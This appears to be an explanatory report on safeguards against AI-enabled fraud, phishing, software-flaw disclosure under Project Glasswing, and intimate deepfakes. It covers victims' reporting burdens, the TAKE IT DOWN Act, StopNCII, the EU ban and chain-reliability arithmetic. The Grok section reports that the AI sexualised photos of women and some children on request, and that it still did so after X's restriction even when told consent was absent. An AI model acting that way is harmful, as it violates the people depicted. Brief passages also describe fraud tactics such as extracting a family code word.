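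Families can agree on a code word in advance and ask for it when a caller who sounds like a relative begs for money, in case the voice is cloned. This works even when the caller claims to have borrowed a stranger's phone, a claim that makes it harder to check the caller's identity by ringing back. But everyone has to remember the word, keep it out of messages that a thief could read, and think to ask for it while frightened. The caller can blame panic for forgetting it, or hand the phone to a supposed police officer who would not be expected to know it. A fraudster can also ring a grandmother in her grandson's voice, ask her to remind him of the word, and use it on his parents the next day, so the person who receives the call should never say the word first.

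With two-person approval, the payment system won't release money until a second employee has approved the payment from a separate account. This can stop a fraud that has convinced the first employee, as long as the second judges independently. Suppose each would notice 30% of frauds. If they judge independently, 49% of frauds get past both (0.7 × 0.7). If the second usually trusts the first and notices only 5% of what the first has missed, 66.5% get past both, hardly better than the 70% that would get past one person alone. A fraudster can encourage that trust by inviting both employees to the same fake video call. It would be safer for the second approver to ring the director than to review the evidence that convinced the first.

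### What would have stopped the Arup fraud

The Arup fraud took long enough for any of these checks to work. According to SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the employee received a message in mid-January 2024 that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and described a secret transaction. After the fake video conference, the employee sent the money to five bank accounts in 15 transfers over about a week. A call to the real chief financial officer after the first transfer could have prevented the other 14.

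HKFP (2024) reported that, according to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had copied the executives from public video and audio on YouTube, and that the footage was pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. The fake colleagues could not have answered a question, so asking for a code word would have exposed the fraud. But someone listening to senior managers give instructions has little reason to interrupt, and a fraudster who can imitate a voice live could answer questions.

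Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether a second person approved any of the 15 transfers. It did say that nobody had compromised its internal systems, so better software security would not have helped. The fraudsters had persuaded an employee with legitimate access to send the money.

### Whether training makes people more careful

Many employers train staff to recognise phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. In each of eight months of 2023, the hospital system sent every employee one simulated phishing email from a set of ten. Employees failed if they clicked on the link.

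The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups of roughly 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static text or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a request to update their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on a notice about the vacation policy. Training barely changed the click rate for the vacation email, which was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in each trained group. Employees also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long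 before.

One reason for the small effect is that most people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one but not finished. Finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself helped somewhat, though the people who finished it may just have been more conscientious. Requiring everyone to finish might help less, because unwilling people can click through the training without learning anything.

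Other field trials support the finding. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees in which people who received training did worse than those who received none. Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, but their participants were volunteers, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material.

By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Recipients clicked in about 12.7% of the emails. If every employee had been equally likely to click each month, about two thirds would have clicked at least once in eight months. Since 56% isn't far below that, the clicks did not come mainly from a small careless minority whom the hospital could have singled out for more training.

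An attacker may also need only one click. If 100 people receive an email and each has a 1.8% chance of clicking, as with the least successful email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 84%.

Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than making a payment, and an employee who clicked might still have refused to type in a password. The trial used only email and took place in 2023, so it can't show how well training works against cloned voices or messages that AI has tailored to the recipient. It also didn't test training in a fixed procedure, such as always ringing back before paying. Such training might work better than teaching people to spot fakes, because the employee doesn't have to become suspicious first.

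HR Dive reports that the researchers advised organisations to focus on technical measures instead. They recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct web domain, and so not on a fake login page, even if it looks genuine to the employee.

### How a software flaw gets fixed

Software owners face a similar problem on a larger scale, because AI models can now find flaws much faster than people fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers obtained similar models. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised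 this access into three tiers in October.

Finding a software flaw protects people only if others act on it. Anthropic itself scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. A person then has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and someone has to report it privately to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers decide how serious it is, write a fix and release a new version, which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

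Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts how many flaws have reached each stage. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude flags a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |
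| Users install the fix | not counted |

The rows don't form a single sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. Some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic also says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Although maintainers are producing more fixes, the number of reported flaws without a known fix has roughly tripled since May, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

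Large companies are under pressure too. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in May to discuss Glasswing while the company struggled to fix flaws fast enough.

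An organisation can fix a flaw quickly when it finds the flaw in code it controls. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another of Anthropic's models on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies not having to report the flaws to volunteers and wait for fixes.

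### The dispute over Anthropic's record

The harshest criticism of the project comes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) summarises his review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. After seven months, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's total of suspected flaws grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

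Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 were only part of the 629 fixes counted there. The larger number is the better measure of how many fixes exist because it includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, but maintainers had never heard about most of these and so could not have fixed them.

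Garrity also misinterprets the duplicates. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, mostly because Anthropic sorted its findings poorly. Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own findings.

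VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Contrary to VulnCheck's argument, this doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if maintainers had fixed the important ones in time, and the figure leaves out thousands of reported flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

The complaint about the burden on maintainers is much stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck's review, Stenberg judged that 19 were not security flaws and 6 were minor, and he had not yet assessed the other 9. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a service that sends maintainers findings without human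 review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 suspected flaws. OSS Scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner, but maintainers have to check them themselves.

Cornelißen notes that curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can read the reports too.

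Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a smaller scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it. Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws the service reported. The sample is tiny and the projects may have been easier to fix, but it seems plausible that maintainers act faster on a few well-checked reports than on many uncertain ones.

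Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. In May it had given three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers still had most of the 90 days that Anthropic allows before publishing a flaw, Anthropic was probably overlooking some fixes that maintainers had released without an announcement, and its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

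The first of those reasons has since weakened, because Anthropic now acknowledges that some serious flaws have passed the 90-day deadline without publication. It also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. But maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average of those early fixes would leave out all the slow ones.

### Shorter deadlines and slow installation

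A week after VulnCheck's review, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time to patch flaws before publishing them. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, and others after 45 days. The policy allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and covers only findings that a person has reviewed.

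Anthropic's reason is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, the chance of finding it within 90 days is about 9%. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days, compared with 26% within 30 days. Keeping the flaw secret for a long time then protects users much less.

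However, the shorter deadline helps only if maintainers finish patches sooner. If they don't, Anthropic will disclose an unpatched flaw to attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a proposed patch with its reports where possible. It also plans to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending one project many reports. Those measures matter more than the deadline, because an earlier deadline doesn't help maintainers clear an existing backlog.

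Users remain exposed until they install a released fix. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix becomes available, instead of 45. With open-source software, a skilled attacker may not need those details, because comparing the old code with the new can reveal the flaw. According to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. At that pace, many systems would still be vulnerable two months after Anthropic published the details.

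### Safeguards that need less attention

People can't pay more attention because attackers send more messages. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and that roughly 15,000 malicious ones could reach its 23,000 employees even with very good filtering. If employees clicked on these as often as on test emails, there would be about 1,900 clicks a month. Without training, there would be about 250 more. If attackers used AI to send ten times as many malicious emails and the filters caught the same share, there would be about 19,000 clicks a month.

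A payment rule works better when there are many fake requests. If the engineering firm's bank holds every first payment to a new account until a second person has confirmed it by telephone, the number of calls depends on how many such payments the firm attempts, not on how many fake requests it receives. Most fake requests never lead to an attempted payment, and the rule catches those that do even when the first employee suspects nothing. The rule mainly burdens honest businesses, because genuine suppliers have to wait for their first payment.

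Banks can also look for fraud themselves. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case reported by the model's developer, but the defence did not depend on the customer noticing anything. Detection by banks could also help families, who have no accounts department to give a second approval.

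With automatic updates, users don't have to hear about a software flaw, judge how serious it is or find time to install the fix. Anthropic advises developers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with users who run software with known flaws. But a faulty update can break many machines at once, so a hospital or power company may reasonably want to test it first. For those organisations, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as two-factor authentication and safer default settings.

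Maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic has reported, so automatic updates and reminders to update would make no difference for those flaws. Paying maintainers, or sending them tested fixes instead of more reports, would do more to protect users at this stage.

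## People shown in intimate deepfakes who must find and report them

Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague needs an ordinary photograph of her face, a few minutes and somewhere to post the result. He never has to contact her, so she may be the last to hear about it. A fraudster who wants a deposit, by contrast, has to contact the engineering firm, which gives the firm a chance to check the request.

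### From finding the picture to searching for copies

Victims learn about the pictures through a casual online search, from friends or from strangers, according to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The woman in the example then has to look for other copies, because each website deals only with the ones it hosts. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, warn that her searches can make the picture more prominent in search results and recommendations. An abusive partner who has put spyware on her phone may also see her searches. Indicator points out that many of these pictures circulate in private groups, where she can't find them.

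Next she has to report each copy. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms between February and May 2026. Facebook and Instagram put intimate images under headings such as bullying or adult content, and TikTok put them under violence or sexual content. Snapchat's closest option was for leaks, or threatened leaks, of the user's nudes, which doesn't describe a fake. She may also have to prove who she is. In 2024, X asked for an official identity document on its form for reporting non-consensual nudity.

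After reporting a deepfake, the victim has to wait, and none of the seven platforms gave a clear date for a decision. TikTok and X said they would hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to others during the review, so she could easily think it had been removed. If the platform does remove the picture, she has to keep searching in case someone posts it again.

### What reporting costs victims

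*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 American adults who had reported intimate images, both real and fake. Hackers had stolen one participant's photographs from Snapchat, and websites posted them with identifying details. The participant completed Google's removal form four to six times, about every 48 to 72 hours, because the sites uploaded the pictures again after each removal. To file a report, the participant had to find the pictures, take screenshots and submit them. "It was traumatizing to look at them again," the participant said.

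Ten participants could say how long it took before they could stop reporting. Three needed less than a day, and the other seven between several months and three years. Some participants deliberately avoided finding out about new copies, so stopping didn't always mean the pictures were gone. Two more participants were still filing reports at the time of the interviews.

The design of the forms caused some of the delay. One participant repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to post her pictures, and then found that Reddit would not let her report him. Platforms responded much faster to lawyers, but few participants had one.

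Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026) describes a different group of 13 survivors of online abuse. Most had lost money, some by paying others to remove material, and none had got everything taken down. Desperate people are also easy to mislead. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

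Neither group of 13 can show how often reporting fails, because people whose images were removed quickly and easily may have had less reason to volunteer. But a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, which Harlan and colleagues cite, suggests that the problem is common. More than half of those who had reported intimate images to a platform received no response, and 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get one.

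### Reporting the same pictures in two ways

The clearest measurement comes from a 2024 study in which Li, Zhang and colleagues generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist and posted each picture ten times on X, using ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 of the posts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

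X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, after about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the other posts in three weeks. It also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group but took no action against the other five accounts.

The study's 50 reports led to fewer than 50 independent decisions. X removed each woman's copyright posts within minutes of each other, so five decisions per group is probably a better count. The copyright reports were also longer, because X had asked for more information after a short one in a trial run. But neither point comes close to explaining why X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group and none of the 25 in the other. The posts had only about eight views each, which might have made them a low priority, but X removed the copyright group with just as few.

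In an interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the study's lead author, Qiwei Li, concluded, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." That conclusion is fair for X in 2024, but the study tested no other platform.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman may have a claim if the deepfake was made from her selfie but not if it was made from a picture on her employer's website. A copyright report also requires her name and address, and X passes these on to the person who posted the deepfake.

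### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and explicitly covers AI-made images. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to run a process for removing such images when they are reported. This requirement covers most services built around users' posts, including social media, messaging and gaming services, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images.

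A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent to its publication
- contact details

The list doesn't include an identity document. The FTC's guide for businesses says the Act also protects people who have no account on the platform. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies" on its service.

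The duty to remove copies addresses a problem seen in trial runs for the 2024 study, when X removed only the post that the researchers had reported and left the same picture up elsewhere, even on the same account. However, the Act does not define "reasonable efforts", and the duty covers only identical copies, which excludes cropped ones.

A platform can also meet the 48-hour legal deadline after most of the viewing has happened, especially as the 48 hours start when someone requests removal, not when the content is posted. The 2024 study cites research in which online content peaked within 30 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) simulated how illegal content of all kinds spreads. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the content, but removal after the delays found on five real platforms, sometimes weeks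 or months, did not. India has set a three-hour limit for some removals.

The deadline helps even less against someone who keeps posting the picture. Suppose he uploads it again 24 hours after each removal, the victim reports it at once, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it. The picture is online two thirds of the time, even though the platform meets every deadline.

### The first months of enforcement

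A platform that breaks the removal rules risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms on the day the rules took effect. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the agency also warned a dozen sites whose AI tools undress people in photographs. The FTC was still asking victims to come forward in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It doesn't appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

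Prosecutors have begun enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, celebrates the first seizures of website domains. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. Such a sentence may deter others, but it doesn't remove copies that other people have saved.

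Indicator checked 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report intimate deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. It did not test whether the reporting forms worked. Victims may also have trouble finding the forms, because a student's review cited by Indicator found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the forms down in search results.

The Act does not require platforms to publish the share of valid requests they fulfil within 48 hours, which would be the most useful figure. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to include these requests in their regular transparency reports. Repeating the 2024 test on X and several other platforms would be even better, because it would not rely on the companies' own counts.

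### Blocking copies with StopNCII

StopNCII, a free service for adults, tries to spare victims from reporting the same picture to one platform after another. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, where software computes its fingerprint. Only the fingerprint goes to StopNCII, which shares it with participating companies. They compare it with pictures on their services and can block or remove a match. According to Harlan and colleagues, the participants include Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X. Crockett, one of Harlan's two co-authors, advises StopNCII.

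Someone who took an intimate photograph and fears that a former partner will post it can register it before he posts it. A deepfake victim usually can't do this in advance, because she doesn't have the picture until she finds it online or someone sends it to her. By then other people have probably seen it, and she has to save a copy of an image she wants removed.

Registering that copy may not stop the next one. Fingerprints can still match after small changes such as compression, but Li, Zhang and colleagues say that people can easily edit a picture enough to get past the filter. A platform could accept looser matches, but it would then block more pictures that have nothing to do with the victim. The person who made the deepfake can also generate a new one from the same photograph of her face, and it will have a different fingerprint.

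Joining StopNCII is also voluntary for platforms, and a site that exists to publish these pictures has no reason to join. The service is most useful for keeping known pictures off the big platforms, where friends, relatives and employers are most likely to see them. The FTC advises platforms to send StopNCII fingerprints of the pictures they remove. If they did this routinely, one successful report could protect a victim on every participating service.

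### False reports and lawful pictures

A fast removal process can also take down pictures that people have a right to publish. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, objects that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no safeguards against false complaints. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it doesn't require them to offer an appeal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes.

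Platforms have a financial incentive to remove pictures even when most requests are invalid. If only one request in 100 were valid, and the FTC penalised only one in 100 failures to act on a valid request, ignoring a request would still cost the platform about $5 on average (0.01 × 0.01 × $53,088). Removing a lawful picture will often cost it less than that, because the picture's owner can't claim damages for a removal made in good faith. Platforms have the opposite incentive with AI labels, because they hear more complaints about wrong labels than about missing ones.

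A platform that fears liability may remove far more than abusive images. An earlier US law, passed in 2018, made platforms more liable for sex trafficking, and Tumblr responded by banning all nudity. The ban finally removed the pictures of one woman interviewed by Li, Kennon and colleagues, who had spent years trying to get Tumblr to take them down. It also removed work that other people had chosen to publish.

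False reports against political speech should be easier to catch than those against sex workers. A moderator can see within seconds that a video of a speech contains no nudity, so 48 hours is plenty of time to check. Pictures of an adult performer don't show whether the performer consented, so a malicious report against a sex worker looks just like a real victim's. Harlan and colleagues propose that platforms remove the picture immediately on the reporter's word, then investigate and allow an appeal. That seems right for most people, since losing a lawful picture for a few days usually does much less harm than a few more days of abuse. But repeated false reports could ruin someone who earns a living from such pictures, so a quick appeal would matter a great deal to them.

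### What happened when X restricted Grok

People shown in intimate deepfakes can find and report them only after someone has made them. In late 2025, X added the image editor of Grok, an AI system from Elon Musk's xAI, to its main interface. Users began asking Grok to edit pictures of women, and in some cases children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise remove their clothes. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images within days.

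At ten minutes per report, reporting every one of those images would have taken victims 500,000 hours. Many of the reports would also have been futile, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts but not pictures of women in bikinis.

In January 2026, X first limited image generation to paying users and then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok's public account stopped posting such pictures in large numbers. But when Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot after the announcement, it still often sexualised the photographs they gave it, even when told that the person had not consented. There seems to be no later count to compare with the 3 million, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

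The restriction on Grok, though imperfect, protected even people who had never heard of Grok and had filed no report. X was in an unusually good position to impose it because the same group of companies ran both the generator and the social network. X imposed it only after a public outcry, so even this safeguard at the source depended on people noticing the harm and complaining.

### The EU's ban

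On 2 December 2026 the EU made such restrictions compulsory. The new rules ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A provider breaks the rules if its system is intended to make such material, as nudify apps are. It also breaks them if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes. This second test extends to general image generators. It would probably have covered Grok in December 2025 if users could reliably get nude pictures from it, though it is less clear whether a bikini picture shows someone's "intimate parts". Deployers break the rules only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

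The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small companies. A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. The fines should worry a large AI company much more than a small anonymous one that can reopen under another name.

Bans on tools, like removal rules, can be too broad. Minnesota has passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps, thinks the law is so badly drafted that it is probably unconstitutional. The EU's ban is narrower in at least one respect, because it exempts edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the sexual activity shown.

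### What reporting is still needed for

The EU ban is only days old, so its effect is unknown. Even with perfect compliance, victims would still have plenty to report, because the ban does not affect pictures that people have already made and saved, or real photographs and recordings, which need no AI. Many of the people Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed were dealing with real photographs or recordings.

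Compliance will also be far from perfect. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable deepfake models, almost all of them aimed at women. A man who has already downloaded one doesn't need a provider's permission to use it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so if he makes pictures of a former partner at home, stopping him is probably a matter for national criminal law. Past crackdowns give little reason for optimism about the websites that trade in such pictures, as the title of *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) indicates.

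Restrictions at the source should still reduce the number of casual offenders, who use whatever tool is easily available. A larger share of the remaining pictures would come from determined people, who are more likely to edit copies, repost them and choose sites that ignore removal requests. Victims as a group would have far fewer pictures to report, but each case might be harder to resolve.

EU rules now also require a provider's safeguards to be able to correct misuse that people report. This works only if the report reaches the company whose system made the picture, and a victim usually doesn't know which company that is. A platform that removes a deepfake could check it for a watermark or content credential and alert the provider, so the victim wouldn't have to file another report.

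## Estimating the reliability of the whole chain

A chain can fail most of the time even when every step usually works. If five people each independently do their part 80% of the time, all five do it only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Most of the measured rates for labels are well below 80%.

### Multiplying the steps

A *step rate* is the probability that one step in a chain succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. If a chain has *n* steps, the probability that it protects someone is

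*P* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

This holds even if the steps influence one another, as long as each rate covers only the cases that passed the earlier steps. For a label, the last rate is how often people who notice it act on it. A survey of how often employees check payment requests would give a different number, because people who notice small labels are probably more careful than average. The last step should also count only people whom the picture would otherwise have fooled, because the label doesn't help an employee who would have rung the director anyway.

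Here is the calculation for an AI-made image on social media.

| Step | Rate | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the image | 80% | assumption |
| The mark survives until upload | 80% | assumption |
| The platform labels the marked image | 65% | 34 of 52 marked uploads, September 2026 |
| The viewer notices the label | 11% | rough estimate from the protest study |
| The viewer acts on the label | 25% | assumption |

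The product is about 1.1%. Of 1,000 viewers whom the image would otherwise have misled, the label saves about 11.

The first rate could be too high. In the survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of image generators had adequate watermarking, and using that figure would halve the result to about 0.5%. But the estimate depends on the share of images that are watermarked, which could be higher than the share of tools because some very popular tools mark every image. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, says the company watermarks all its AI-generated images.

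The 25% is probably too high. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels of all kinds taken together lowered people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.15 standard deviations. If half the viewers would otherwise have shared it, and willingness follows a bell curve, this drop would stop about 12% of those would-be sharers. The "AI-generated" label alone had no significant effect on sharing. For written political arguments, the last rate may be close to zero, since Gallegos and colleagues found that labelled messages were just as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

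### What an audit already includes

An estimate of the whole chain's reliability can easily count the same failure twice. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 36 of their 59 test uploads (61%), but seven of those uploads came from Luma, a generator whose files carried no machine-readable mark. Platforms labelled two of the seven. The 61% therefore already reflects some failures to mark files, and the rate for marked files is 34 of 52 (65%).

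The same team's check of ordinary posts combines even more steps. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes found through general search terms. A deepfake could lack a label because the generator never marked it, the mark was lost or the platform ignored it, so the 33% replaces the first three rows of the table. Multiplying it by the last two rows gives 0.33 × 0.11 × 0.25, or about 0.9%. Also multiplying by the two 80% assumptions would count those steps twice and give 0.6%, which is about a third too low.

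Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives 42%, which is within the sampling range for the 33% figure (roughly 20% to 47%). So the assumptions are not wildly off, though they may be somewhat optimistic for this kind of post.

The same mistake can occur with experiments on labels. The average effect on everyone who was shown a label already includes the people who missed it, so multiplying that effect by the experiment's noticing rate counts them twice.

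With a result near 1%, the safeguard almost certainly wouldn't protect the accounts employee, who has only one payment to make. But a popular post reaches enough people for the label to help some of them. If 160,000 people saw a deepfake (the median number of views in the audit) and it would have fooled half of them, the label would protect about 700 people.

### Which step to improve

Raising one step rate by *d* raises the whole product by *d* times the product of all the other rates. The gain is therefore largest where the rate is lowest. Starting from 0.9%, ten extra percentage points have these effects:

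- more labelling (33% to 43%) gives 1.2%
- more noticing (11% to 21%) gives 1.7%
- more action (25% to 35%) gives 1.3%

Perfect labelling would only triple the result, to about 2.8%, whereas perfect noticing would raise it to about 8%. On these figures, a platform that already reads most marks should make its labels more conspicuous before it tries to catch the few files it still misses.

The rule compares equal gains in percentage points, but those rarely take the same effort. Instagram's labelling rose from 14% to 82% between two audits about six months apart, and human attention probably can't be improved that quickly. Improving one step can also change another. If labels become large and appear on every post with a trace of AI, people may learn to ignore them.

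### How much the samples can show

Indicator found in March 2026 that Instagram had labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). If those images were a random sample, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. The interval for Instagram's 14 of 17 in September is about 59% to 94%. These intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the improvement.

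The real uncertainty is wider because the images were not independent. Indicator reports that the result depended on the tool, the upload device and the platform, and that the failures "were not random". If Instagram ignores one file of a certain kind, it will probably ignore others like it. Suppose the 105 images fell into 15 groups of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The sample would then give about as much information as 26 independent images (105 divided by 1 + 6 × 0.5), and the interval would widen to about 6% to 32%. Testing more tools and devices would narrow the interval much faster than uploading more pictures from the same tool.

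Uncertainty about noticing matters far more. The protest study is compatible with a noticing rate anywhere from 1% to 20%. Combined with a labelling rate of 20% to 47% and the same 25% rate for action, this means the chain could protect as few as 0.05% of viewers or as many as 2.4%. Both extremes are unlikely, but another upload audit would barely narrow the range, because most of it comes from the poorly measured noticing rate.

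### Several routes to the same protection

The engineering firm doesn't have to rely on the label. It may also have a call-back rule, and its bank may hold unusual payments. If a harm has several possible routes to prevention, with reliabilities *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and the routes fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₘ), or 1 − ∏(1 − *r*) for short.

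Suppose the label works 1% of the time, the call-back 60% and the bank's hold 30%. Together they prevent 1 − (0.99 × 0.4 × 0.7), or about 72%, of such frauds. Without the label, the figure is still about 72%.

The result of this formula depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example from a different part of AI safety, training AI systems to behave well. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10% of the time.

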